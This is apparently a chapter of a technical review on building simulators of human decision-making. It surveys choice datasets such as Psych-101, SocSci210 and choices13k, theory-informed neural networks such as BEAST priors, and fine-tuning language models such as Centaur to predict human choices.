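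Binz and colleagues selected experiments that had public data on every trial and tasks they could put into words without losing much information, and they aimed to cover a broad range of topics. They wrote the transcripts by hand. Each transcript covers one participant's complete session, from the instructions to the last answer, with every human choice inside double angle brackets. The brackets mark the words the model is trained to predict, so that it learns to forecast choices and not to recite instructions. The wording stays close to the original instructions, with some simplifications, and a transcript can have at most about 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words).

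Reusing published data is risky because a language model may already have memorised them, which would make its forecasts look better than they are. Binz and colleagues checked each paradigm for signs of memorised text and found none.

The number of participants varies greatly between experiments. One categorisation experiment has 85 people who made 29,776 choices, about 350 each, while an experiment with four slot machines has 869 people who made 125,952, about 145 each. Because each person makes many choices, ten million choices contain less independent information than they would if each came from a different person. Another hundred choices by the same person can show how that person learns, but they add little information about how people differ.

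Psych-101 also lacks most information about the participants, such as age, personality and income. Its successor, Psych-201, adds some of this. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*) put out a public call on social media for researchers to submit transcripts. The dataset has 208,021 participants and 25,906,599 responses, including those in Psych-101. Where available, the records give age, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and answers to questionnaires. Giving existing language models these details barely improved their predictions, but none of the models tested had trained on Psych-201.

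The new experiments include moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, judgments of grammar, attempts to spot phishing emails, a learning task run in 11 countries and several studies of how children make decisions. The organisers set aside 10% of the participants in each dataset, up to 100, for testing. They checked submissions only for obvious formatting and programming errors. Sharing the work among many laboratories made the larger dataset possible, but it also made the transcripts depend on many people's judgment about what to include and how to word it.

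### Automatic extraction: SocSci210

Kolluri and colleagues automated the conversion for experiments from Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences, a US programme that runs peer-reviewed experiments on nationally representative samples. These experiments typically show different groups different versions of a text and then ask everyone the same questions. In one example, a 29-year-old woman who describes herself as somewhat liberal reads about a high-school graduate who will attend a private university without going into debt. She then rates from 1 to 6 how likely she would be to recommend studying history.

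The researchers downloaded 443 projects, which left 321 studies after they removed duplicates. An AI agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini-high read each study's description, questions and data files. It identified the experimental conditions and the outcome questions, then wrote a program to match each participant's answers with what that person had read. If the program failed, the agent tried again. It succeeded with 210 studies, about two thirds. For many of the others, it could not write working code, and it skipped studies that did not describe what participants saw.

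The resulting dataset, SocSci210, has 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people. A study counted as a success if the program ran without errors and produced some output for the rows of data. Those checks would miss a reversed answer scale or two swapped conditions, which would teach a simulator the wrong effect. Kolluri and colleagues avoided manual corrections to keep the process fully automatic, so anyone using the data would benefit from comparing a sample of records with the original studies.

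SocSci210 has about 480 responses for each combination of text and question, enough to estimate how answers vary across the population. Each record contains one answer and detailed personal information, but not the person's earlier answers. Psych-101 has long histories of each person's choices but few personal details. A simulator could learn from SocSci210 how conservatives and liberals tend to respond to a message, and from Psych-101 how someone's next choice depends on their last ten.

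| Dataset | Participants | Responses | Responses per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| choices13k | about 12,000 sessions (estimate) | 242,879 | 20 |
| Psych-101 | 60,092 | 10.7 million | 178 |
| Psych-201 | 208,021 | 25.9 million | 125 |
| SocSci210 | 400,491 | 2.9 million | 7 |
| Text-detection study | 2,452 | 21,263 | 9 |

These totals overlap, because Psych-101 contains data from choices13k and Psych-201 contains Psych-101.

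### Starting from nothing: the text-detection study

Researchers with a new task may find no suitable records in these collections. Shu and colleagues wanted to train a language model to write hints that help people recognise AI-written text. To do this, they needed to predict how readers would respond to thousands of hints that no one had seen.

They took Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release and had a language model write an AI version of each. For every text, they used two hints from a pool written by three language models. The hints pointed out features of the text without revealing who wrote it. Unpaid volunteers on a public research website then read a text and a hint, guessed whether a person or an AI wrote the text, and saw the correct answer. The site never showed anyone the same text twice and prioritized the text-hint pairs with the fewest decisions so far.

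After four months, 2,452 volunteers had made 21,263 decisions about 2,712 texts, or 3.9 for each pair. They were right only 51.3% of the time. Volunteers made 8.7 decisions on average, and only 5% made more than 25. Volunteers are unpaid, but at this pace it would take almost four years to collect as many judgments as choices13k has.

Shu and colleagues trained a simulator on these decisions. They passed each text and hint through the language model Qwen 3.6, then trained five small neural networks to turn the model's internal representation into a probability that a reader would say "AI". The simulator's forecast is the average of the five. Its accuracy on new texts was 71.0%, against an estimated ceiling of 72.9%, the accuracy of always predicting the majority answer for each pair of text and hint.

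This ceiling is too high, because each person's own answer counts towards the majority and there are so few decisions per pair. If four people all flipped a coin, the majority answer would still match 69% of their decisions on average. A simulator should therefore normally fall several points short of the ceiling on new texts. Coming within two points is surprisingly good, and would be worth confirming with more readers per text.

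The simulator also leaves out the volunteers' earlier decisions and the feedback they received. In a later experiment with 693 people, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 1% with each trial. The effect is small over the ten or so trials people typically completed, but it could matter in a longer session.

Shu and colleagues also tested whether a language model could replace the volunteers. They had Qwen 3.6 make the same number of decisions and trained a second simulator on them. They then used each simulator to train a hint-writing model and tested the hints on new participants, who were right an estimated 63.7% of the time with hints based on human records and 55.1% with hints based on artificial ones. This is probably because Qwen identified 76.4% of the texts correctly, so its decisions were a poor guide to the mistakes people make. However, the researchers had asked Qwen to classify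 the texts itself. Asking it to guess what a typical reader would say might have produced more realistic records.

### Who and what is missing

All of these datasets leave out large parts of human behaviour. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 has a strong bias towards people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, even though it includes some cross-cultural studies. Psych-201 is more diverse, but researchers contributed whatever data they had, so its participants are not a representative sample of any population. SocSci210 represents the United States well but includes nobody from elsewhere. The text-detection study collected no information about its volunteers, so nobody can check whom they represent. A simulator trained on such data may still predict the choices of people in other countries, but testing this requires records of those choices.

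Written transcripts also exclude tasks that depend on images, sounds or movement. Some tasks can be put into words only by changing what the person has to do. In the categorisation experiment, people looked at shapes and had to notice that size mattered, but the transcript mentions size every time, as in "a big black square". Psych-201 even includes experiments on judging brightness, where a transcript has to replace what people saw with words or numbers. SocSci210 keeps only questions with a fixed set of answers, so it cannot show what people would say in their own words.

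Finally, most of these records cover each person in only one experiment. Someone who turns down a coin toss for $100 may also be cautious about borrowing money or changing jobs, or may only dislike gambling. Even with millions of sessions, researchers can't tell which is true unless the records follow the same people through several kinds of decisions.

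## Training a neural network on choices, with and without theory

A neural network can learn from records of people's choices without anyone first writing down how people decide. It performs very poorly on small datasets, but researchers have found two ways to use psychological theory to improve its predictions.

### From twelve numbers to a probability

For choices between gambles, the input is the list of twelve numbers from the choice prediction competitions. These include the payoffs and probabilities of both gambles, the block of trials and whether the odds were hidden. The network that Bourgin and colleagues used passes these numbers through three layers of 200, 275 and 100 units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a nonlinear function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer.

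A final unit turns its own sum, z, into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If z is 0.85, the network predicts that 70% of people will choose the first gamble. The softmax rule for two options is the same formula, where z is the difference in value times the person's sensitivity. The network therefore uses the same choice rule as the theorist but learns how to compute z.

The weights start random. During training, a program compares each predicted choice rate with the observed one, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the squared error, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. It goes through the data many times.

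The bends matter because a gamble's worth depends on payoff times probability, and a weighted sum cannot multiply two of its inputs. Linear regression is such a sum, and its error on choices13k, the set of 13,006 gambling problems, is 4.02, compared with 1.03 for an ordinary network. These and all later errors are mean squared errors multiplied by 100, so an error of 1 means that predictions typically miss by 10 percentage points.

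### Why small datasets defeat it

The 2015 competition supplied 90 training problems with five blocks of trials each, or 450 examples. A fully connected network of this size has about 86,000 weights, while BEAST, the theory of mental sampling that served as the competition's baseline, has six free parameters. A huge number of weight settings can reproduce the 450 choice rates, and most of them predict choices in new problems poorly.

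An ordinary network trained on the twelve numbers scored 7.39 on the test problems, typically missing by 27 percentage points. BEAST scored 0.99. Always predicting 50% would score 8.3 if choice rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

Other standard methods did little better. Nearest neighbours, which predicts each new problem from the most similar problems in the training set, scored 7.15. It struggles because problems with similar numbers can produce opposite choices. In the experiment by Erev, Ert and colleagues, people preferred 3 for certain to 2 for certain in 97% of choices. If the 2 became a 4, nearly everyone would switch, although only one input would have changed. A training set of 90 problems contains few such pairs, so a learner without assumptions is unlikely to learn where choices flip.

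### Teaching the network a theory first

Bourgin and colleagues dealt with this by training the network on a theory's predictions before showing it any human choices. They call the result a cognitive model prior. For the 2015 competition, they proceeded as follows:

1. They generated the set of about 100,000 pairs of gambles from which they later drew the problems for choices13k. They removed duplicates, anything that overlapped with the competition, and pointless problems such as a choice between two identical gambles.
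2. They ran BEAST on every pair and recorded the choice rate it predicted.
3. They trained a network, starting from random weights, to reproduce BEAST's predictions from the twelve numbers.
4. They continued training the same network on the human choice rates, with a learning rate (the size of each step) of 0.000001. In the third step it was 0.001, a thousand times larger.

The last stage uses small steps to keep the network from losing what it learned from BEAST as it adapts to a few hundred human examples. The researchers also made the network sparse, with fewer than 10,000 weights. It began with a random subset of the possible connections, and after each pass through the data the program removed the weakest ones and added new ones.

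For the 2018 competition they repeated the procedure with about 85,000 problems and an updated BEAST. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) uses a smaller synthetic set of 20,000 choices labelled by BEAST to prepare models for a set of human choices between lotteries described in words.

The scores below are those that Bourgin and colleagues report for the two competitions. A dash means that they give no figure.

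| Model | 2015 test | 2018 test |
|---|---|---|
| Network, raw numbers only | 7.39 | – |
| Random forest, raw numbers only | 6.13 | – |
| BEAST | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Competition winner | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Network with features from BEAST | 1.81 | – |
| Random forest with features from BEAST | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Ensemble that also uses BEAST's forecast | 0.70 | – |
| Network with cognitive model prior | 0.53 | 0.48 |

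The prior cut the network's typical error in the 2015 test from 27 points to about 7. With the prior, the network beat every earlier model in both competitions, by 24% in the first and 16% in the second. The finished network predicts choices from the twelve numbers alone, without running BEAST.

These results deserve a little less weight than the winners' scores because the competitors could not see the test results, whereas Bourgin and colleagues worked with published test sets and searched about 20,000 network settings. They warn that researchers can end up tuning their models to a public test set, which is partly why they collected choices13k.

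In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Tobias Thomas and colleagues retrained the network on the 2015 data and got the same score of 0.53, against 0.98 for BEAST. On the 2018 test problems with a matching format, that network scored 0.64 and BEAST 0.76. The prior still helped, but the network's lead over BEAST shrank from 46% to 16%.

### Why imitation helps, and when it could mislead

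A human choice rate based on 16 people is typically off by about 11 points when the true rate is 70%. A rate from 4,000 agents simulated with BEAST is off by less than one point and takes very little computation to generate. The network can therefore train on 100,000 nearly noiseless examples of how choices respond to payoffs and probabilities. It then needs the human data only to correct BEAST's mistakes, which is a much smaller task than learning everything from scratch.

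One can think of the theory as a group of imaginary participants whose answers the researcher adds to the real ones. In the 2015 competition, BEAST predicted the next person about as well as the average of 12 observed people did, so suppose it counts as 12 participants. It predicts that 41% of people will accept a coin toss to win or lose $100, while the observed rate was 22%. The combined estimate depends on how many real people have answered:

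| Real participants | Number who accept | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 41% |
| 10 | 2 | 31% |
| 100 | 22 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 220 | 22% |

Fine-tuning a network differs from this calculation because correcting the prediction for one problem changes weights that affect many others, which helps if the theory makes the same mistake on all of them. But the pattern is similar, and when trained on all of choices13k, the networks with and without the prior performed almost equally well.

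A wrong theory therefore does the most harm when human data are scarce, which is also when researchers have most reason to rely on one. If the theory is wrong about a type of problem that the human data do not cover, fine-tuning cannot correct the error. For instance, BEAST's predictions were far off when people chose between 3 for certain and a gamble that paid between 2 and 6 with unknown odds. A network trained to imitate BEAST would start with that error and keep much of it unless the human data included similar problems. The tiny learning rate makes this worse because it preserves what the network learned from the theory, including the mistakes.

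Bourgin and colleagues used only BEAST as a source, so they leave open whether expected utility or prospect theory would have worked well enough. The competitions provide some indirect evidence. According to Erev and colleagues, some entrants in 2015 started with predictions based on prospect theory's assumptions and refined them with machine learning, but all the top models built on BEAST. Those entries may have had other weaknesses. Agassi and Plonsky found that prospect theory did better on problems researchers had designed by hand, so the best theory to imitate probably depends on the questions the simulator will be used for.

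Bourgin and colleagues also suggest gentler ways to use a theory than starting from its predictions. During fine-tuning, the network could be penalized when its predictions differ from BEAST's, or when its weights move far from their pretrained values. A researcher could adjust the strength of the penalty to how much they trust the theory, though the paper does not test either idea.

### Giving the theory to the learner as features

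The other route is to give the learner better inputs. In *Psychological Forest*, Plonsky, Erev and colleagues derived features from psychological theory and added them to the description of each problem. Some features are simple, such as the difference between the gambles' expected values. Others, such as the probability that one gamble will pay more than the other by any amount, reflect psychological findings. People often care about this probability, and BEAST's unbiased sampling tool relies on the same idea.

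The learner in their title is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts problems into groups with yes-or-no questions and predicts the average choice rate in each group. A tree given only the raw numbers would need a great many splits to approximate expected value. If the difference in expected value is also an input, the tree can split directly on which gamble pays more on average.

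The features reduced the forest's error in the 2015 test from 6.13 to 0.87 and the ordinary network's from 7.39 to 1.81, which was still nearly twice BEAST's error. The network still had to learn how to combine the features, and 450 examples were too few for that. The best version, an ensemble that also used BEAST's forecast as a feature, reached an error of 0.70.

BEAST-GB, which won the 2018 competition, refined BEAST with gradient boosting. This method also uses decision trees, but it builds them one after another, and each new tree predicts the remaining errors. If BEAST's forecast is too high for a certain kind of gamble, a later tree can lower it for those gambles without changing the others. BEAST-GB scored 0.57, compared with 0.70 for BEAST and 0.68 for the organisers' baseline, a random forest. The team that submitted BEAST-GB also developed the cognitive model prior, and their own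 network later beat BEAST-GB with 0.48.

Bourgin and colleagues prefer the prior because making features requires someone to take a theory apart, which takes expertise and may be possible in several ways. Labelling synthetic problems only requires running the theory. Features do have one advantage, which is that the learner receives the theory's contribution separately and can ignore it where it doesn't help.

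On large datasets, models trained with and without theory perform about equally well. Thomas and colleagues trained several models on most of choices13k and tested them on the rest. A random forest with psychological features scored 1.03, while a support vector machine with the same features and a network with a cognitive model prior both scored 1.00. Their network without any theory scored 1.30, but this gap is hard to interpret because Bourgin and colleagues reached about 0.95 on the same dataset without a prior. The two groups' networks without theory may have scored differently because they were trained differently.

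Features seem to help tree-based methods even with thousands of problems. Bourgin and colleagues report an error of 1.41 on choices13k for a random forest given only raw numbers, well above the 1.03 that Thomas and colleagues obtained with features. The two groups split the data differently, so the comparison is rough.

### What 13,000 gambling problems revealed

With this much data, a network can also help test the theories. In a 2021 paper in *Science*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues trained a series of networks on choices13k. The first networks had to follow a classic theory such as expected utility, but could learn the best curve for the value of money. The researchers then removed the constraints step by step. In the last network, which predicted people's choices best, the value of a payoff could depend on everything else in the problem, including the other gamble.

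This matters because expected utility and prospect theory both value each gamble on its own. If that were right, information about the alternative would not improve the forecast of a gamble's value, however flexible the model. According to *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology*, people seem to use a mixture of the older theories, and the mixture changes with details of the gamble such as its largest payoff, its smallest payoff and how much its outcomes vary. A small dataset could hardly have shown this, because it takes many problems of each kind to see that different rules fit different kinds.

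Models other than flexible networks may also capture these patterns. *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model* (2024) presents AS-BEAST, a version of BEAST adapted with machine learning. On the largest public dataset of this kind, it predicted choices about as well as deep networks and better than the original BEAST, while still giving explanations a psychologist can read. BEAST's basic ideas may therefore have been sound, with most of its error coming from its specific settings.

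*Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models* (2022) questions what such accuracy means. It starts from the finding that prospect theory captured almost all the predictable variation in how people priced a set of lotteries, so no model using the same information should reduce its error by more than about 5%. Yet the latest models' reported errors are nearly 50% below prospect theory's. The two figures come from different tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to. People priced lotteries in one and chose between pairs of gambles in the other, and a theory can capture nearly all the predictable variation in a narrow set of questions but miss much of it in a broader set. Still, some of the extra accuracy may reflect the particular dataset instead of human decision-making in general.

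Thomas and colleagues found that some of it does. They trained models on either the 2015 laboratory data or choices13k, whose participants worked online, and tested each model on both:

| Model | Error on 2015 test | Error on choices13k test |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.98 | 2.53 |
| Network with prior, laboratory choices | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Same network with added noise | 1.43 | 1.53 |
| Network with prior, online choices | 1.38 | 1.00 |
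| Network without prior, online choices | 1.94 | 1.30 |

A network trained without a prior on some 10,000 problems from choices13k predicted the laboratory choices about half as well as BEAST did. Starting from BEAST helped, but the network still did worse than BEAST alone. Transfer was also poor in the other direction, with fine-tuning on laboratory choices making the network slightly worse than BEAST at predicting the online ones.

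To find the reason, Thomas and colleagues looked for the problems on which the two networks disagreed most. These were often problems where one gamble was clearly better. The network trained on online data predicted choice rates closer to 50%, as one would expect if more of the online participants were guessing or not paying attention. They then added noise to the network trained on laboratory data by assuming that some people guess at random and that the rest choose less consistently than in the laboratory. This lowered its error on choices13k from 2.77 to 1.53 and accounted for more than half of the difference between the datasets.

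The noise made the same network much worse at predicting the laboratory choices, so it reflects the online sample rather than something missing from the theory. A flexible network learns whatever pattern is in the records, so it cannot separate noise specific to a sample from behavior the theory leaves out. Predicting attentive people requires a sample that behaves like them, and having ten times as many problems does not replace it. The noisy records may still be the right ones for predicting how people click through an online survey.

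### Strategic games

Zhu and colleagues applied the same approach to games, where, unlike in a gamble, a player has to guess what someone else will do. They generated 2,416 two-player games with two options per player, 17 times as many games as in the largest earlier collection. They recruited 4,900 people to play 20 games each without feedback. The 4,673 who finished made 93,460 decisions and received a total of about $9,300 in base pay.

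Suppose you choose between A and B while another player chooses between C and D. A pays you 17 if the other player picks C and 30 if they pick D. B pays you 34 if they pick C and 15 if they pick D. A person who treats the other player's choice as a coin toss expects 23.5 from A and 24.5 from B. Game theorists call this level-1 reasoning. A level-2 player first works out what a level-1 opponent would do. If that opponent would pick C, A is worth 17 and B is worth 34. With the softmax rule and a sensitivity of 0.2, the level-1 player then chooses A 45% of the time and the level-2 player 3% of the time.

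Zhu and colleagues fitted theories of this kind to part of the data, then compared their predictions for the rest with those of a network that received only the eight payoffs. They scored each theory by its completeness, using random guessing as the naive forecast and the network's error as the best achievable one. Nash equilibrium scored 22%. A model with level-1 reasoning, noisy choices and risk aversion scored 82%, even though it used the same few parameters for every game.

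The remaining 18% could have had many causes, so the researchers let a neural network set the theory's parameters, adding one at a time. In one version, the network sets the player's sensitivity for each game based on the payoffs, and the ordinary formula then computes the forecast. This keeps the model interpretable, because the network can affect the forecast only through a number with a known meaning. When both the player's own sensitivity and the sensitivity they expect of their opponent could vary between games, a level-2 model reached 96%. Letting the depth of reasoning vary as well added only one percentage point.

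People therefore seem to choose more randomly in some games than in others, and the researchers attribute this to the games' difficulty. They built a complexity index from features of the payoffs, such as how many steps of reasoning the equilibrium requires and how hard the trade-offs between options are. In a second experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new people, players took longer over games with a higher index (a correlation of 0.23) and were less sure of their answers (0.24). Both correlations are weak, but they support the explanation because the index came from choices alone, without data on time or confidence.

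The 82% is encouraging for a researcher with a small budget, since a few dozen games might be enough to fit a handful of parameters. Discovering the rest required thousands of games, but anyone can now calculate the index from a new game's payoffs and use it in a simple model without repeating the experiment. The percentages compare each theory with a network, not with a noise ceiling, so a theory could match the network completely and still miss patterns in people's choices that the network also missed.

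### Adding simulated decision-makers

All the methods so far use theory to predict how people respond to payoffs. Eilam Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games*, used theory to prepare a network for opponents missing from its human data. In their game, a computer program plays a travel agent and shows the participant one review of a hotel. The participant decides whether to go, then finds out whether the hotel was good, and the two play again with another hotel. Different programs follow different strategies. One might always show the most flattering review, while another might pick a review that represents the hotel fairly.

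The dataset has about 87,000 decisions by 245 people. The researchers trained their models on people who had faced one set of programs and tested them on other people who had faced a different set. The test is hard because a participant whom a program has misled several times behaves differently from one who has faced an honest program, and the training data may contain few histories like those in the test.

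To fill the gap, they created artificial decision-makers that improve with practice. These follow simple rules, such as trusting an agent that has been reliable so far or judging the hotel by the text of the review. They let these decision-makers play against a much wider range of agents and added the resulting records to the human ones. This raised accuracy on the hardest 15% of cases by 7.1%.

The artificial players are much cruder than BEAST, and nobody would use them alone to predict what people do. They were useful because their games exposed the network to many sequences of honest and misleading reviews that no participant had seen, while training on the human records kept its predictions close to how people respond. Collecting the same variety from people would have required recruiting participants to play against every new agent.

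## Fine-tuning a language model on human choices

A language model can take any choice described in words as input, and it has already learned from a vast amount of text in which people weigh options and explain their decisions. The easiest way to use one as a simulator is to describe a choice and ask it what people would do. The answers are often poor, so researchers fine-tune the model by continuing its training on records of human choices.

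### Why asking the model is not enough

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested five language models on 9,831 gambling problems from choices13k. They asked each model which gamble a participant would pick, what share of participants would pick each gamble, and which gamble the model itself would pick. The three questions gave similar results.

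When the models had to answer immediately, their forecasts were noisy. GPT-4-Turbo's forecasts had the highest correlation with people's choices, at 0.60. Further analysis suggested that GPT-4-Turbo sometimes ignored the probabilities and treated all outcomes as equally likely. When the models reasoned step by step first, they mostly predicted that people would pick the gamble with the higher expected value. GPT-4o's forecasts had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices.

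Reasoning also made the forecasts overconfident. A model that works out the expected values gives the same answer nearly every time, so it predicts that either everyone or no one will pick a gamble. GPT-4-Turbo's mean squared error with reasoning was 16.0 (multiplied by 100, as in the previous section), or a typical miss of 40 percentage points. Linear regression on the twelve numbers had an error of only 4.0 on choices13k, although the problems were not exactly the same. GPT-4o came closer to people's choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would do.

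A researcher could easily overlook these mistakes, because people also expect others to be more rational than they are. In a second task, Liu and colleagues had the models infer what someone wanted from their choices, and GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human judges. A convincing forecast can therefore be wrong, and researchers can only find the error by comparing the forecast with records of real choices.

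These models date from 2024, but newer ones also simulate people badly when researchers only prompt them. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash simulate the participants in social science experiments. It measured effects by Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation. The models' estimates were off by at least 1.25 on average, and psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.8 large.

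One cause is that the simulated participants answer too much alike. Suppose two groups average 4.0 and 4.5 on a rating scale. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standardized effect is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. If the simulated answers have the same averages but a standard deviation of only 0.25, the effect is 2.

### Centaur's recipe

*Turning Large Language Models into Cognitive Models* (Binz and Schulz, 2024) showed that a pretrained model contains more information about human choices than its own predictions suggest. Binz and Schulz ran descriptions of choices through LLaMA, a language model with 65 billion parameters, and saved the activity of its last layer as a list of numbers. They then trained a logistic regression to predict people's choices from those numbers, leaving LLaMA unchanged.

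In one task, people chose repeatedly between two slot machines. LLaMA's predictions had a log loss of about 0.69 nats per choice, no better than random guessing. The regression on LLaMA's activity had a log loss of about 0.39, compared with 0.43 for a specialised psychological model. It also narrowly beat BEAST on choices13k. A regression on the activity of an untrained network did worse, so some of the useful information came from LLaMA's pretraining on text.

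Centaur, which Binz and colleagues built a year later, adjusts the layers of the language model as well. Training works as follows:

1. Take the transcript of one person's session from Psych-101, the collection of 160 experiments.
2. Run the text through Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. At every position, the model gives a probability for each possible next token.
3. Wherever the person responded, calculate the negative log-likelihood of that response. Ignore all other positions.
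4. Change a small set of added weights slightly to lower the average of these numbers.

The model isn't trained on choice rates, but if 70% of people press the same key after the same text, it minimizes its average loss by assigning that key a probability of 70%.

Ignoring the other positions matters because Psych-101 has about 254 million tokens but only 10.7 million choices, or one choice for every 24 tokens.

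To save memory, Binz and colleagues kept Llama's own weights fixed, stored them at reduced precision and trained only low-rank adapters. In each layer, a table of weights W turns an input X into an output Y, and the adapter adds a correction:

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

If the layer has h inputs and o outputs, W has h × o weights. L₁ has h × r weights and L₂ has r × o, where r is the rank. α sets the strength of the correction. Centaur uses a rank of 8, so L₁ reduces the input to eight numbers, and L₂ computes the correction from them. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, W has 67 million weights, while L₁ and L₂ together have about 131,000.

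The adapters add about 100 million parameters to the model, an increase of 0.15%. That is still roughly ten parameters for every choice in the dataset, so overfitting is a real danger. The network that failed on the 2015 competition data had about 190 weights per example and started from random values, whereas Centaur starts from a model that can already make reasonable predictions. Binz and colleagues stopped after one pass through the data because longer training led to overfitting. With 32 sessions per update, that pass took only about 1,700 updates and ran for about five days on a single A100, a graphics processor for data centres.

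To forecast a decision, a researcher writes out a new situation up to the moment when the person responds, then reads off the probability the model assigns to the token for each option. If an option takes several tokens, the researcher multiplies their probabilities. Unlike a prompted chatbot, the model does not have to state a percentage or answer the same question many times.

### Results on held-out participants

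On held-out participants, Centaur's error was 0.44 nats, compared with 0.58 for Llama before fine-tuning and 0.56 for a collection of 14 cognitive and statistical models. Centaur beat these specialised models in all but one experiment.

Llama came surprisingly close to the specialised models without any training on these experiments, but it had the advantage of seeing each person's earlier choices. Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model with one set of parameters for everyone, so the model did not predict more cautious choices for a person who kept avoiding risk. A language model can pick up such a habit from the transcript. Some of Centaur's lead probably comes from adapting to individuals, which would fit the earlier finding that it did no better than the specialised models on two tasks when it could not see previous responses.

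To check whether any kind of fine-tuning would have helped, the researchers also tested versions of Llama that other developers had trained to follow instructions, play roles or reason. None predicted people's choices better than the original, so the improvement seems to come from training on human choices.

### Which model to start from

Llama 3.1 70B is a base model, trained only to predict text. Most people use post-trained models, which developers have trained further to be helpful assistants, solve problems or process images. Post-trained models are easier to prompt, but they appear to be worse models of human behaviour.

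In the 2026 paper introducing Psych-201, the larger successor to Psych-101, Binz and colleagues compared base models from three families with their post-trained versions. They scored each model on the probability it gave to people's responses and reported the differences as Cohen's d, here the gap between two models' scores divided by the scores' standard deviation. Post-training made predictions worse by an average of 0.11 for instruction-following models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for vision models. For comparison, Centaur improved on Llama by 0.20 for held-out participants, although on a different dataset.

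The gap is growing. For instruction-following models in Alibaba's Qwen family, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models kept getting better at predicting people over the same period, so a researcher who switches to the newest instruction-following model may miss much of that progress.

Post-training makes models worse at predicting human choices, and overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation. Overconfidence alone would not change which choice a model rates most likely, but Binz and colleagues found that accuracy fell too. The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning, plausibly because developers reward correct answers, which trains away the mistakes that people make.

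Fine-tuning on human choices is also a form of post-training, but it improves a model's predictions of human decisions. On Psych-201 tasks outside its training data, Centaur's predictions were better than its base model's by an average of 0.28. The harm that post-training usually does to these predictions therefore comes from the goals developers train for, not from further training itself.

All this makes a base model the natural starting point, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the disadvantage would remain after fine-tuning on choices. Training on millions of choices might erase most of it, as it does with the performance gap between smaller and larger models.

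### How large the model needs to be

Oh and Gobet repeated Centaur's training with fourteen smaller base models, from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, and varied the adapter rank from 4 to 64. They averaged their scores over 38 tasks, while Centaur's 0.44 is an average over individual responses, so the two are not comparable. They therefore reproduced Centaur and scored it the same way as their own models, which gave 0.524 nats.

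By this measure, fine-tuning improves predictions about ten times as much as increasing model size does. Fine-tuning improved the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters from 0.731 to 0.528. The fine-tuned model with 14 billion parameters was only 0.019 better. Larger models predict people better before fine-tuning, so they have less left to learn from the choices.

A higher adapter rank can make up for a smaller model. The table shows the size needed to match the reproduced Centaur on held-out participants:

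| Adapter rank | Parameters needed to match Centaur's 70 billion |
|---|---|
| 4 | 8 billion |
| 8 | 3 billion |
| 16 | 1.7 billion |
| 32 or 64 | 0.6 billion |

At rank 64, the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 0.513, slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter model at rank 4. A low rank limits how far fine-tuning can change a model, and a small model needs to change more. The comparison with Centaur is slightly uneven because Oh and Gobet stored the fixed weights at higher precision, which may have helped their models.

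At rank 16, the smallest Qwen model trained in about 4 hours and the 14-billion-parameter model in 39 hours, while Centaur took five days on the same type of processor. However, the model must be able to process a whole session. Half the sessions in Psych-101 are longer than 4,183 tokens, and the longest has 44,599. One model could process only 4,096 tokens at a time, so it lost 40% of the trials.

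These results apply to new people in familiar experiments. On these tasks, a Qwen3 model ten times larger scored 0.062 nats better before fine-tuning, but only 0.014 nats better afterward. On new experiments, the larger model kept most of its advantage. If the disadvantage of post-trained models follows the same pattern, choosing a base model over a post-trained one will matter most for a simulator that has to handle unfamiliar tasks.

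### Rewarding accurate choice rates

Centaur learns from individual choices, but some datasets report only the share of people who picked each option. A language model can learn to write those shares as text. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 13,100 problem descriptions from choices13k. Each description was paired with an answer such as 29% for option A and 71% for option B.

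Ordinary fine-tuning treats these numbers as strings of symbols. If the right answer is 71, writing 69 earns no credit for being close. The researchers therefore also tried reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's own answers. The model writes 12 answers to each problem, each consisting of some reasoning and a forecast, and every valid forecast earns a reward:

reward = 1 − |predicted share − observed share|

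An answer also earns a small bonus for putting the forecast after the reasoning in the correct format. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. If the observed share is 71%, forecasts of 65%, 50% and 90% earn 0.94, 0.79 and 0.81. Their average is about 0.85, so in a group of just these three, training would make the first more likely and the other two less likely.

This reward works only when each share is based on a reasonable number of people. If each record held one person's choice, coded as 0 or 1, the reward would equal one minus the error rate, so training would push the model towards certainty. Centaur's loss can use a single answer from each person without this problem.

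On 1,462 new problems, the model trained with reinforcement learning had a mean squared error of 1.48, compared with 1.44 for ordinary fine-tuning and 1.55 for a version of fine-tuning whose loss counted only the numbers, as Centaur's does. These differences were not statistically significant. All three models were far more accurate than the prompted ones. But Zhu and colleagues note that Peterson and colleagues' best neural network, which takes numbers as input, had an error of only 1.13, so a researcher who only needs to predict choices between gambles gains no accuracy from using a language model.

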